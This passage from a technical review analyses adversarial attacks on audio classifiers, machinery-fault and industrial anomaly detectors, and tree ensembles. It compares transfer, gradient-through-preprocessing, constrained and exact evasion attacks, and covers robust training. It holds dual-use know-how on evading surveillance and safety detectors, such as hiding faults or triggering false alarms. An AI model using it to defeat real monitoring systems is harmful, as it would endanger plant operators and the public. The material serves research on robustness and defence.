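Esmaeilpour and colleagues removed the processing steps one at a time to find the cause. Without the autoencoder, robustness fell by 6.33 points against attacks on neural networks and 9.18 points against attacks on support vector machines. Without the SVD step, it fell by 4.17 and 6.18 points. The researchers suggest that both steps smooth away the fine detail where adversarial changes probably lie.

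However, removing the autoencoder also lowered accuracy on clean sounds by 7.94 points. If robustness here means accuracy under attack, this general loss explains part of the drop in robustness. Under attacks on convolutional networks, the pipeline still correctly classifies about two-thirds of the sounds it gets right without an attack, so losing 7.94 points of clean accuracy would by itself lower accuracy under attack by about 5.4 points. That leaves only about one point of extra protection from the autoencoder, and none from the SVD step. Under attacks on support vector machines, the proportion is about half, and the same calculation leaves about five points for the autoencoder and two for the SVD step.

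The pooled images are a further test because, as the paper describes them, they skip these steps. The pipeline was just as robust on them. Network attacks had an average rate of 49% on pooled images and 50% on enhanced ones, and the evasion attack had a rate of 60% on both. Enhanced images did not make the networks more robust either, but this may only be because the attacker changed the images after enhancement, which therefore could not remove the changes.

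The advantage therefore more likely comes from the last part of the pipeline, where SURF and the clustering reduce each zone to a short description, though the quadratic kernel may also help. The experiment cannot separate the two effects because it used SURF features only with the quadratic support vector machine and never tested that machine on other features.

### Attacking through the preprocessing

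Smoothing stops a perturbation only if it removes the part of the image where the perturbation lies. Suppose the SVD step removes 90% of the amplitude of a perturbation computed on AlexNet, because most of it lies in the weak patterns that the step discards. An attacker who knows about the step can build the perturbation from the strong patterns instead, and it will keep almost all of its amplitude.

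The attacker could compute gradients through most of the pipeline. Sharpening is a weighted sum of neighbouring pixels, and the autoencoder is a neural network. SURF adds up differences in brightness, and distances from cluster centres change smoothly. If any step assigns a zone only to its nearest cluster, its output changes abruptly, but an attacker could replace that step with a weighted average, as Papernot and colleagues did for nearest neighbours in 2016. Zhang and colleagues computed gradients through an entire brain-signal pipeline in 2020.

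Esmaeilpour and colleagues report no such attack. They give gradients for the support vector machine with respect to its input features, but do not explain how to turn changed features into a changed spectrogram. It is also unclear whether they computed the evasion examples on the pipeline or on the linear machine. An attacker with full knowledge could therefore probably exceed the pipeline's rate of about 60%.

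In *Mirage Fools the Ear, Mute Hides the Truth*, Su, Jin and colleagues (2025) successfully attacked newer sound classifiers through their fixed preprocessing, which converts the waveform to a mel spectrogram. The attack follows the gradient back through that conversion and perturbs the waveform so that a detector reports an event that did not happen or misses one that did. It changed 81.81% of the intended time steps for a network with convolutional and recurrent layers and 91.77% for a transformer.

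### Turning a changed spectrogram back into sound

Most of the attacks on networks in these experiments alter the spectrogram image, so an attacker outside the system would need a sound that produces the altered version. Esmaeilpour and colleagues consider this straightforward because they treat waveforms and spectrograms as fully interchangeable.

A sound and its image are interchangeable only if the phase is included, and even then only for some images. With phase included, the four-second clip described earlier becomes about 64,000 numbers computed from 32,000 samples. Neighbouring frames share half their samples, so an attacker who edits one column without adjusting the next usually creates an image that no sound could produce, much like the impossible feature values in the accelerometer tests. Conversion software then returns a sound whose spectrogram only approximates the edited one,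 and part of the perturbation may disappear. There is no evident way to recover a sound from the pooled image, which adds three different pictures together.

In *Cross-Representation Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (2019), Koerich, Esmaeilpour and colleagues used 1,000 music clips from ten genres to attack a convolutional network that takes Fourier spectrograms as input. They rebuilt the sound from the altered magnitudes and the original phase, then classified it with a second convolutional network trained on waveforms.

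| Sound | Spectrogram network, accuracy | Waveform network, accuracy | Signal-to-perturbation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unperturbed | 75.84% | 77.99% | – |
| FGSM | 17.35% | 27.91% | 14.62 dB |
| BIM | 11.58% | 33.35% | 20.19 dB |

Rebuilding the sound from an unaltered spectrogram did no harm, so the perturbation caused the loss. Koerich and colleagues did not test random noise as a control, however, so their results don't show whether the perturbation's direction mattered. In *Adversarial Attacks in Sound Event Classification*, Subramanian, Benetos and colleagues (2019) tested other networks on short sound effects and found that white noise at 20 dB changed 21.14% of labels, while FGSM at the same level changed 31.14%. Koerich and colleagues also did not run the rebuilt sounds back through the spectrogram network, which would have shown how much of the original effect survived.

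Four listeners heard a difference in every pair of original and perturbed clips, though most described only slight background noise. For mel spectrograms, Koerich and colleagues had to estimate the phase to rebuild the sound, and the result was too noisy to use even without an attack.

In *From Environmental Sound Representation to Robustness of 2D CNN Models* (Esmaeilpour, Cardinal and Koerich, 2022), attacks made directly on the waveform reduced the performance of several networks by 30% on average. However, multiplying the perturbed waveform by a small random number restored the correct label.

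False alarms may also be easier to cause than missed detections. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Audio Surveillance Systems*, Ntalampiras (2022) altered the mel spectrograms fed to a network that recognises gunshots and car crashes. At ε = 0.1, the saliency map attack turned ordinary street sounds into false alarms almost every time. The best attempt to make gunshots and crashes look like background succeeded about 15% of the time, at ε = 1. Ntalampiras suggests that a loud, abrupt event is hard to smooth away. In his examples, the attack tended to add elements to the spectrogram instead of distorting those already there.

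### Small perturbations and later comparisons

Adversarial examples can almost entirely fail to transfer between sound classifiers when the perturbations are small. Subramanian and colleagues attacked the waveforms of five networks, four of which take mel spectrograms as input and one the waveform itself. DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack fooled each source network on at least 97% of sounds, with perturbations mostly about 50 dB below the signal, or 0.3% of its amplitude. Only 0% to 10% of the examples also fooled another network. Just 0.20% of those computed on the DenseNet spectrogram network fooled the waveform network, which is also a DenseNet, and none of those computed on the other three spectrogram networks did.

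Using the same three collections as in 2019, Esmaeilpour and colleagues found in 2022 that attacks transferred between AlexNet, GoogLeNet and ResNet-18 far more often than Subramanian and colleagues had reported. The average transfer rate was 58% for MFCC images, 62% for Fourier spectrograms and 69% for wavelet spectrograms. Esmaeilpour and colleagues recommend MFCCs for this reason, although ResNet-18 was least accurate with them. The difference between the two studies probably comes from the attacks, since DeepFool stops just past the source model's decision boundary, while the 2022 rates are averages over a range of attack budgets. In the related task of speech denoising, *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?* (2025) reports that imperceptible attacks generally failed to transfer between designs, or even between three versions of one design.

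The 2022 study excluded support vector machines and random forests from its main tests because ResNet-18 was more accurate. No comparison from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested them alongside convolutional networks and transformers under the same attack. *Evaluating CNN with Stacked Feature Representations and Audio Spectrogram Transformer Models* (Binandeh Dehaghani, Pena and Aguiar, 2026) uses ESC-50 and UrbanSound8K to compare accuracy and the need for data and computing power, but does not test attacks. *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification* (2025) tests two closely related convolutional networks and leaves transformers to future work.

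Su and colleagues attacked both a convolutional-recurrent network and a transformer, but with a larger budget for the transformer (0.05 versus 0.02). Which model was more affected also depended on the attack. The Carlini-Wagner attack changed 91.30% of the intended time steps for the convolutional-recurrent network and 99.11% for the transformer, while an attack confined to part of the recording changed 76.65% and 50.86%, respectively. The 2019 pattern of transfer between networks and support vector machines therefore remains unconfirmed for current sound classifiers.

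## Machine and industrial sensors: neural networks and tree ensembles

A worn bearing changes how a motor vibrates, so an accelerometer can reveal the fault before the motor breaks down. In condition-based maintenance, a classifier estimates a machine's condition from such measurements, and engineers use the estimate to decide on repairs. Similar classifiers check power grids, charging stations and clean rooms for anomalies. Many take a short table of features as input instead of a waveform, and tree ensembles tend to be accurate on tables. Researchers have mostly tested these ensembles with perturbations computed on a neural network.

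### Bearing faults from twelve features

*Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks on Condition-Based Maintenance Capabilities* (Habibollahi Najaf Abadi, 2021) used Case Western Reserve University's public recordings of motor vibration, taken by an accelerometer 12,000 times a second. The motor's bearings were either normal or had damage to a ball, the inner ring or the outer ring. The study reduced each tenth of a second, or 1,200 samples, to twelve features. Ten describe the shape and size of the waveform, and the other two give the frequency and strength of the largest peak in its spectrum.

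The study compared nine algorithms by F1 score. For each class, this score is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of windows assigned to the class that really belong to it) and recall (the share of the class's windows that the classifier finds), so it is low if either is low. Seven algorithms reached the study's threshold of 0.95. The other two were naive Bayes, at 0.91, and AdaBoost, a boosted ensemble, at 0.57.

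The source model was a dense network with three hidden layers, separate from the nine. It was trained on 40% of the data, and the targets were trained on another 40%. FGSM perturbed the features of the remaining 20%. The table gives F1 scores for six of the seven targets. The score of the seventh, a linear support vector machine, also fell from its initial 0.95.

| Target model | Clean | FGSM, ε = 0.05 |
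|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Support vector machine, curved boundaries | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Small dense network | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Decision tree | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| Random forest | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Quadratic discriminant analysis | 0.96 | 0.52 |

The features appear to be standardised, so ε = 0.05 is a twentieth of a standard deviation, a change that sensor drift alone could cause. This small budget helps explain why nearest neighbours held up. Changing twelve features by 0.05 each moves a window by at most 0.05 × √12, or about 0.17. With k = 1, no attack within this budget can change the label if the closest stored example of the correct class is at least 0.35 closer than that of any other class.

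The way the data were split may also have helped this method. Windows from one recording resemble each other, so if some are used for training and others for testing, each test window has near-copies among the stored examples. *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models* (2025) splits the Case Western data by recording to prevent this, which leaves 72 signals for training. Habibollahi Najaf Abadi does not mention such a split, and without one the near-perfect scores on clean data would also be too high.

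Quadratic discriminant analysis did worst, probably because it models the correlations between features. It fits a bell-shaped distribution to each class, and several of the twelve features are closely correlated. For example, a vibration signal has a mean near zero, so its standard deviation almost equals its root-mean-square value. Suppose two standardised features normally differ by only about 0.01. An attack that raises one by 0.05 and lowers the other by 0.05 makes them differ by about 0.1, ten times the usual amount, which counts as overwhelming evidence against the correct class under the fitted distribution. No real vibration could produce that combination. Random noise might do similar damage, but the study has no random-noise control.

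### Why the forest did worse than the single tree

In the accelerometer comparison, a random forest was generally harder to fool than a single tree, but here it was easier. At ε = 0.03, the forest mislabelled 705 of 4,351 windows and the tree mislabelled 240. Of the forest's errors, 498 were normal windows labelled as ball faults, while the tree labelled every normal window correctly. On faulty windows, the forest made slightly fewer errors than the tree, 207 compared with 240. The forest's low score therefore comes mainly from mistaking normal windows for ball faults, perhaps because many of its trees have a threshold close to the values of normal windows.

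Habibollahi Najaf Abadi warns that attacks could delay failure detection, but the attack tested mostly caused false alarms and confusion between types of fault. Of about 3,700 faulty windows, the forest labelled three as normal, the small network four and the tree one. Hiding faults would require an attack that targets the "normal" label, which the study did not test.

### Six networks on the raw vibration

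Chen and Yan (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks on Machinery Fault Diagnosis*, perturbed the Case Western waveforms themselves and attacked six deep networks directly. They did not test transfer, but their results show how much the ranking of network designs depends on the attack. Untargeted FGSM fooled AlexNet, a convolutional network, on 65.8% of windows, the lowest rate of the six. Targeted PGD made AlexNet give the attacker's chosen label on 96.5% of windows, but succeeded on at most 31.3% for any other network.

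Chen and Yan attribute AlexNet's weakness to its lack of normalisation layers, which rescale the signal inside a network. Adding one made AlexNet harder to fool, and removing normalisation from the other networks made them easier to fool. Some of the low targeted rates are doubtful because PGD probably missed perturbations that would have worked. One convolutional network gave the attacker's label on 19.45% of windows under FGSM but never under PGD, although PGD used about five times the perturbation power.

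The perturbations were also larger than they seem. The signal-to-perturbation ratio was about 17 dB for most FGSM attacks and 6 to 9 dB for untargeted PGD, and these figures understate how strong the perturbations were relative to the vibration alone. Chen and Yan scaled each waveform to between 0 and 1, which adds a constant offset that counts as signal power.

### Tree classifiers on power-grid measurements

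*Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Cybersecurity Defences in Industrial Control Systems* (Anthi, Williams and colleagues, 2020) reports tests of a random forest and a single decision tree on data from a small power-grid testbed. Of the 128 features, 116 came from four units that measure voltage and current waves against a common clock, and the rest came from logs. The classifiers had to separate records of cyberattacks on the grid from benign records, which included natural faults. The researchers altered the malicious records by using the saliency map attack on a dense network, then gave the altered records to both tree-based classifiers.

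They report that the forest lost up to 16 percentage points of F1 score and the tree up to 20. The published counts support these figures, with the forest falling from 0.67 to 0.51 and the tree from 0.66 to 0.46, although the text gives the forest's lowest score as 0.57. At those settings, the forest still detected 56% of the malicious records and the tree 45%. (In cross-validation on the training data, the clean scores had been much higher, at 0.93 and 0.87. Anthi and colleagues do not explain the difference.)

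These were the worst results among many combinations of the attack's two settings, which control how many features it changes and by how much. The forest's score rose at most combinations. At one of them, the forest detected 95% of the altered malicious records, so the attack had made them easier to recognise. An attacker who could not test the target would not know which settings to use. The single tree's score fell at most combinations, which fits the accelerometer results better than the bearing results.

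### Charging records and clean-room sensors

The broadest test of tree ensembles in this area comes from Meskini, Alcaraz and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of Transferable Adversarial Evasion Attack Detection in IoT and Industrial ADS*. They attacked six anomaly detectors trained on each of two datasets. One records electric-vehicle charging sessions with six features: energy, fee, charging time, session time, connector type and charging speed. The other comes from a testbed that imitates a semiconductor clean room. Its eleven features include temperature, humidity, gas and air-quality readings, as well as the states of lights and control knobs.

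Four of the targets were tree ensembles: a random forest and the boosted ensembles CatBoost, LightGBM and XGBoost. The other two were a multilayer perceptron (a dense network) and a deeper neural network. The source model was a dense network with layers of 128 and 64 units. The attacker had the training and test data but did not know the target's design.

Meskini and colleagues used PGD, the momentum attack and two attacks developed for images. The translation-invariant attack is designed to find perturbations that still work when the image shifts slightly, and the diverse-input attack applies random changes to the image while computing the perturbation. The reasoning behind the translation-invariant attack does not carry over to tables, where a shift would put the fee in the column for charging time, but the attack gave nearly the same results as PGD and momentum. The diverse-input attack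 was much weaker on the charging data, where CatBoost still had a detection rate of 0.798 at the largest budget.

The detection rate is the share of anomalous records that a detector flags. The table shows it under the momentum attack.

| Target model | Charging, ε = 0 | 0.11 | 0.91 | Clean room, ε = 0 | 0.11 | 0.91 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | 0.921 | 0.835 | 0.508 | 0.978 | 0.940 | 0.754 |
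| LightGBM | 0.892 | 0.812 | 0.493 | 0.963 | 0.896 | 0.679 |
| Random forest | 0.910 | 0.828 | 0.492 | 0.955 | 0.903 | 0.664 |
| XGBoost | 0.908 | 0.829 | 0.506 | 0.970 | 0.881 | 0.687 |
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.927 | 0.886 | 0.597 | 0.582 | 0.567 | 0.493 |
| Deeper network | 0.725 | 0.680 | 0.499 | 0.478 | 0.478 | 0.478 |

On the charging data at ε = 0.11, each tree ensemble lost about 9% of its detections, the multilayer perceptron 4% and the deeper network 6%. At ε = 0.91, the ensembles lost 44% to 46%, the multilayer perceptron 36% and the deeper network 31%. Whether the trees were built independently or one after another made almost no difference.

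On the clean-room data, the ensembles again lost more performance than the networks, but they remained the better detectors because they had performed so much better before the attack. Even at ε = 0.91, each ensemble found more anomalies than either network found without an attack.

Meskini and colleagues also list attack success rates, which make the attacks look much less serious. They define the success rate as the share of anomalies that the detector misses, so CatBoost's detection rate of 0.508 on the charging data should give 49.2%. They list 7.61%, averaged over three attacks with similar results. The listed rates for tree ensembles on that dataset are a little under one-sixth of what the definition gives, which would fit if the researchers divided the missed anomalies by all records, including normal ones. They judge that evasion becomes threatening above ε = 0.11, where they put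 the success rate at around 2%. By their detection rates, the tree ensembles miss 16% to 19% of anomalies at that budget, about half of which they would miss without an attack.

### Are tree boundaries more sensitive?

Meskini and colleagues suggest that the ensembles lost more on the clean-room data because their decision boundaries are more sensitive to perturbations. Another possibility is that the targets differ in how closely they resemble the source model. The source is a neural network, but the two target networks lost the least on both datasets, so sharing a model family with the source does not explain the pattern. In the bearing study, the small dense network also lost less than the tree or the forest.

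Still, two networks can share a design and have different decision boundaries. On handwritten digits, Katzir and Elovici found that a perturbation's success against other networks barely predicted its success against forests. The forests seem to have failed for different reasons than the networks did, which is compatible with the sensitivity explanation but does not show that forests are more sensitive than networks. Meskini and colleagues do not report how often each target agrees with the source on clean records or how well the attacks worked on the source itself, and we would need both to test the two explanations on the industrial data.

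The clean-room networks are poor evidence for either explanation because they were weak detectors to begin with. A detector that finds only about half of the anomalies probably finds the obvious ones, which are harder to disguise. A more accurate detector also finds borderline cases, which are the easiest to disguise.

More strangely, the deeper network detected 63 to 65 anomalies under every attack at every budget. The test set probably contained 134, since the clean-room detection rates are all multiples of 1/134. The network may have relied on features that the attacker could not change, such as the alert light. Or Meskini and colleagues may not have rescaled the sensor readings, which they do not mention doing. Networks often train badly on features with very different ranges, while scale makes little difference to trees.

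The multilayer perceptron on the charging data is a better test of the sensitivity explanation, because it had the highest clean detection rate of the six and its rate still fell only about half as much as the ensembles' at ε = 0.11. It also had the highest F1 score averaged over all budgets, so it did not keep its detection rate just by flagging more records. This result supports the explanation, but it comes from one network on one dataset.

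XGBoost shows the clearest sign of a sensitive threshold. On the clean-room data, it stopped detecting nine anomalies at ε = 0.01 and only three more by ε = 0.11. Many records must have been very close to one of its thresholds. The other three ensembles still detected all the anomalies they had caught before when ε was 0.01, so tree ensembles do not necessarily have this weakness.

The direction of the perturbation may hardly matter here either. In a linear model, the advantage of a computed perturbation over random noise shrinks as the number of inputs falls, from about twentyfold for an accelerometer window of 384 numbers to about 2.2-fold for the charging data, where the attacker can change at most five features. Random noise alone might therefore cause a large part of the losses, but Meskini and colleagues did not test it.

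Studies of other tabular data differ on how sensitive trees are. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) finds XGBoost highly susceptible to a random search guided by the model's scores and attributes this to its piecewise-constant output. But on network traffic, *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) reports that even an exact search could barely evade XGBoost or a random forest at ε = 0.2. In the same study, control perturbations with random signs changed detection by at most a few points.

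### Artificial anomalies

The charging data originally contained only normal records. To create anomalies, earlier researchers made random changes to 20% of the records and labelled them anomalous. An attack with a large budget could undo such a change and restore an ordinary charging session. A detector that then labels the record "normal" is correct, but this still lowers its measured detection rate.

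The clean-room anomalies are more realistic because they include events such as high temperature and excessive humidity during operation. However, their labels came from another detector, an unsupervised one trained on normal data. The six targets therefore learned to reproduce that detector's labels and were evaluated against them, including its mistakes.

Large budgets are also a problem because, if the features ran from 0 to 1, ε = 0.91 would let the attacker report a normal temperature for an overheated room without computing a perturbation. Meskini and colleagues acknowledge that budgets above 0.3 are usually not considered stealthy, though that convention comes from work on images. Their results at ε = 0.11 are more informative about adversarial examples.

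### What limits on each feature do to an attack

Meskini and colleagues placed two limits on the attacker. A mask prevented changes to categorical features such as connector type, and clipping kept every other feature within its valid range. The more any detector relies on categorical features, the more the mask protects it. For example, if a tree tests connector type first, the attacker cannot change which branch the record takes at that test.

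Clipping reduces the practical difference between large budgets. On a scale from 0 to 1, an attack that lowers a value of 0.3 can subtract at most 0.3, whether ε is 0.31 or 0.91. This may be why the damage levelled off. On the charging data, CatBoost's detection rate fell by 8.8 percentage points between ε = 0.11 and 0.21 but by only 1.7 points between 0.81 and 0.91. Meskini and colleagues describe the decline as linear, but that fits only the smaller budgets.

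As in the accelerometer comparison, clipping does not preserve the relations between features, and neither does the mask. An attack can make a car's charging time longer than its session, which is impossible, while keeping both values within range. In the clean-room data, it can push apart two temperature readings that should roughly agree. Such contradictions may have made the perturbed records easy to recognise. A separate CatBoost model that Meskini and colleagues trained to detect them reached F1 scores of 0.93 to 0.95 on the charging data and 0.99 on the clean-room data.

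*ConAML* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with an example of three current meters, one on a wire and one on each of the two branches it splits into. The first meter's reading must equal the sum of the other two. An attacker who changes one reading has to adjust another to match, or a simple check will reveal the change. The paper's attack uses the gradient to change some of the readings and calculates the rest from the physical relations.

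The attacks were tested on neural networks, including one that detects anomalies in a water-treatment plant. When the attacker controlled five flow meters, an unconstrained white-box attack reduced the network's accuracy on anomalous readings to 0%, using perturbations with an average L2 size of 2.85. Having to respect the pipes' layout forced the attacker to make smaller changes, averaging 0.75, but accuracy still fell to 0%.

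The same experiment shows how the form of a perturbation affects how well it transfers between networks. When Li and colleagues used a source network to compute a separate perturbation for each set of readings, the target network still classified 53.2% of the altered readings correctly. They then assumed that the attacker could not see the other sensors, and looked for a perturbation that worked across many possible values of those sensors. The target's accuracy fell to 2.3%, although the attacker knew less. Perturbations that have to work in many situations probably depend less on the details of one source network.

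An attack that ignores the relations between sensors can make a detector look safer than it is. In *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation*, Nishad, Mukhoty and colleagues (2025) attacked dense networks trained on data from two water plants. They learned a relation between the sensors from normal readings and counted an attack as successful only if the altered readings still satisfied it. With the same L2 limit on the size of the changes, ordinary PGD succeeded on 32.8% of readings from the treatment plant, while an attack that accounted for the relation succeeded on 91.2%. On data from a water-distribution plant, the rates were 1.0% and 25.6%.

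Neither study tested tree ensembles, so it is unclear how such relations between readings would affect their ranking against networks. To move one reading across a tree's threshold, the attacker would also have to change the readings tied to it. Those changes could send the record down other branches, either towards the wrong label or back to the correct one.

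## Whether decision trees survive attacks designed for them

A perturbation computed on a neural network may fail to change a tree ensemble's label because the ensemble is robust, or only because the perturbation missed its thresholds. The transferred attacks on industrial detectors cannot distinguish between these explanations. An exact attack can, because it either finds the smallest perturbation that changes the label or proves that none exists within the allowed size. The supposedly optimal attack on the accelerometer tree succeeded less often than a transferred one, so it could not establish whether the tree was robust.

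### The nearest box with another label

The thresholds on the path to a leaf define a box in input space. Suppose a leaf requires a > 0.55 and b > 0.70. An input with a = 0.50 and b = 0.50 reaches the leaf if a rises by just over 0.05 and b by just over 0.20. The leaf is therefore 0.20 away in L∞ distance.

In general, if the leaf's box runs from lₜ to rₜ for each feature t, its distance from the input x is

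maxₜ max(lₜ − xₜ, xₜ − rₜ, 0)

The smallest change that evades a decision tree is the distance from the input to the nearest leaf region with a different label. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019) show in *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* that one pass through the tree finds this distance, in time proportional to the number of nodes. An exact attack on a single tree is therefore fast enough to run on every test example.

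### One leaf from every tree

In an ensemble, the input reaches one leaf in each tree, and the sum of the leaves' values determines the label. The attacker has to find a set of leaves, one per tree, whose sum gives a different label. Each leaf covers a box in the input space, and the chosen leaves' boxes must overlap because a single input has to lie in all of them.

Suppose two trees monitor a machine using features a and b, and a negative total means "fault". Tree 1 gives −1 if a ≤ 0.55 and +1 otherwise. Tree 2 gives +0.6 if a ≤ 0.45. For larger a, it gives −2 if b ≤ 0.70 and +0.5 if b is higher. The input (0.50, 0.50) has a total of −3. An attacker who wants to hide the fault has these combinations to choose from:

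| Tree 1 leaf | Tree 2 leaf | Total | L∞ distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| a ≤ 0.55 | a > 0.45, b ≤ 0.70 | −3 | 0 |
| a ≤ 0.55 | a ≤ 0.45 | −0.4 | 0.05 |
| a ≤ 0.55 | a > 0.45, b > 0.70 | −0.5 | 0.20 |
| a > 0.55 | a > 0.45, b ≤ 0.70 | −1 | 0.05 |
| a > 0.55 | a ≤ 0.45 | +1.6 | impossible |
| a > 0.55 | a > 0.45, b > 0.70 | +1.5 | 0.20 |

A change of 0.05 pushes either tree towards "normal", but a has to move in opposite directions for the two trees. The smallest evasion changes both features and is just over 0.20 in size. A search that changes one feature at a time and keeps the best result would miss it, because it would lower a to 0.45, reach −0.4 and stop when no further single change helped.

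Six combinations are easy to check by hand, but a hundred trees with 16 leaves each have 16¹⁰⁰ combinations. *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph, 2015) turns the search into a mixed-integer linear program, which minimises a weighted sum under linear constraints, with some variables restricted to 0 or 1. Each threshold test has one of these 0-or-1 variables to record whether it is true, and each leaf has a variable to mark whether it is active. The constraints allow one active leaf per tree, make it agree with the tests on its path and require the total to change sign. They also keep tests on the same feature consistent. For example, if a ≤ 0.45 is true, then a ≤ 0.55 must be true, which rules out the impossible row of the table.

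The problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves it quickly for every ensemble. In tests by Chen and colleagues, the exact program took 0.012 seconds per example on a small breast-cancer model and over an hour per example on the HIGGS physics data.

### When the attacker can change every feature

Kantchelian and colleagues compared seven classifiers that told handwritten 2s from 6s. For each of 100 test images that all seven labelled correctly, they looked for the smallest perturbation that fooled each classifier. The boosted trees and the random forest had error rates of 0.25% or less, but they were consistently the easiest to fool, whether perturbations were measured by L0, L1, L2 or L∞. The researchers had to use approximate searches for the neural network and the curved support vector machine, which may overstate the robustness of those two. But the search was exact for two linear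 models, and both tree ensembles were easier to fool than those as well.

The zero-valued background pixels that may have hurt Katzir and Elovici's forests could have hurt these trees too. Still, the result shows that a classifier without a gradient is not necessarily hard to attack.

A weak attack can make a tree ensemble seem much more robust than it is. Chen and colleagues compared the exact program, which finds the smallest perturbation that works, with an attack that only queries the model for labels. Features were scaled from 0 to 1. On a set of web-spam pages, the query attack's average perturbation was 0.027, about 36 times the true minimum of 0.00076. On another dataset, ijcnn1, the query attack averaged 0.047 and the true minimum averaged 0.030. The size of the overestimate therefore depends heavily on the model and data.

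### Exact attacks on data derived from sensors

*Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019), by largely the same team, reports exact attacks on trees trained on Ionosphere, a small set of radar returns with 34 features. A single tree correctly labelled 92.9% of the test examples, and the smallest perturbation that fooled it averaged 0.096 on a scale from 0 to 1. Two inexact attacks found perturbations close to this minimum, averaging 0.109 and 0.113. For comparison, the budget of ε = 0.5 in the accelerometer study allowed changes of up to a quarter of each feature's range.

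The ijcnn1 data come from a 2001 neural-network competition, and Prokhorov (2015) links them to Ford's research laboratory. They are apparently engine measurements, which the competition's winner transformed into new features. An ensemble of 60 boosted trees reached 98.0% accuracy on them, but the smallest successful perturbation averaged only 0.031. The team used only the query attack on Sensorless, a dataset describing the condition of electric motors, because the exact program handled only two classes and Sensorless has 11. The perturbations this attack found averaged 0.023, and the true minimum can only be smaller.

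These averages do not show how many examples lie close to a change of label. In *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models*, Chandra, Gupta and colleagues (2025) ran a verification program on 2,200 test points from ijcnn1 and found 258 where the label changed within a small fixed distance. Not all of these changes are clear errors. For 35 points, the training data contained both classes within that distance, so a change of label is unsurprising. For 137, all nearby training examples had the same label. The other 86 had too few neighbours to judge.

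Chandra and colleagues also found places where the label changes and then changes back as one feature rises slightly. An attack that tests only the two ends of a feature's permitted range would miss such a narrow band, and random noise would seldom land in it. An exact search would always find the band because it checks every interval between thresholds.

### Network traffic with half the features locked

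The most thorough recent test gave the opposite result, but it used network traffic instead of sensor signals. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) tested classifiers that detect malicious traffic. Each record describes a flow, a series of packets exchanged between two computers, using 82 numbers such as its duration and packet sizes. The attacker tried to disguise malicious flows as harmless ones.

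The attacker could alter only 42 of the 82 features, mainly the timing and size of the sender's own packets and some totals for the whole flow. It could not change the server's replies, protocol fields or TCP flags (control bits in the packets). Changed values had to stay within the range of the training data, whole numbers had to stay whole, and each minimum, mean and maximum had to stay in order. Within these limits, the attack budget, ε, was generous. The study set it on standardised logarithms, and ε = 0.5 let the attacker multiply or divide a typical changeable feature by about five.

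The table shows the percentage of malicious flows that each classifier detected at ε = 0.5. The query attack tries both ends of each feature's permitted range and keeps any change that lowers the classifier's score. The tree-aware search instead tries values just above and below the thresholds in the trees.

| Model | Random signs | Transferred PGD | Query attack | Tree-aware search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
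| Random forest | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 99.3 |
| XGBoost | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.3 | 99.2 |
| Convolutional network | 96.7 | 75.8 | 18.7 | – |
| Transformer | 98.8 | 97.4 | 66.7 | – |

The query attack used 2,253 flows in each of five runs. The transformer was much less robust than the trees under this attack, a difference that testing with transferred PGD alone would have mostly missed.

The study then ran the exact search on both tree ensembles at ε = 0.2 and ε = 0.5, using up to 200 flows per run from each of six families of malicious traffic. The search found 55 evasions and left 49 cases undecided, together about 0.5% of an estimated 20,640 cases. This estimate covers two models, two budgets and five runs, and assumes 1,032 flows per run, the number the tree-aware search used under the same cap. It fits the published percentages. At ε = 0.5, the detection rate was between 98.8% and 99.3%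 for the forest and between 99.3% and 99.7% for XGBoost.

At ε = 0.2, the exact search put XGBoost's detection rate at 100.0%, but the tree-aware search had reduced it to 99.7%, which should be impossible with the same flows and limits. In the simpler tree-aware search, rounding and reordering the features after each step may have pushed some of them slightly outside the budget. The discrepancy is too small to change the conclusion that these trees were very robust under these conditions.

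### How locked features can produce robustness

The two-tree example shows how such limits can protect an ensemble. If b is locked at 0.50, the attacker can reach only totals of −3, −0.4 and −1, so no change to a can hide the fault. If b were free, the attacker would need a change of only about 0.20 to hide it.

The traffic study suggests that many splits in its trees use the locked features, but it did not check this. Locking cannot be the whole explanation, because the convolutional network faced the same limits and detected only 18.7% of the flows under the query attack. A network adds up small effects from many free features, which may be enough to outweigh the locked ones, but changing free features cannot alter the outcome of a tree's test on a locked feature.

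The alarm threshold probably helped the trees as well. The study set it so that only about 1% of harmless flows triggered an alarm. If harmless flows rarely score above 0.1, for instance, the attacker has to bring the forest's score below 0.1, so making half of the trees misclassify the flow is not enough.

None of this protection applies when an attacker can change the waveform freely. If a tree is trained on raw samples, the attacker can change every value it tests. If it is trained on statistics of the waveform, the attacker can change all of those too, though not independently. The exact program can include linear relations between features, but not quadratic ones such as that between the mean and the root-mean-square value. Without the quadratic relations, the program gives a lower limit on how much an attacker must change the features, but it cannot show that any real signal would produce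 that change.

### Training trees to resist attack

Ordinary training chooses the threshold that best separates the training examples, even if many of them lie close to it. Robust training assumes that an attacker can move any example within ε of the threshold to the other side, and chooses the split that does best in the worst case. In an example from Chen and colleagues' work on robust training, one split labels eight of ten points correctly but mislabels all eight under attack, while another labels seven correctly with or without an attack.

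On Ionosphere, this method raised the average smallest perturbation for a single tree from 0.096 to 0.358. Accuracy also rose from 92.9% to 98.6%, but this is a difference of only four correct answers on a test set of 70 examples. On ijcnn1, the perturbation rose only from 0.031 to 0.037, and accuracy fell from 98.0% to 95.9%.

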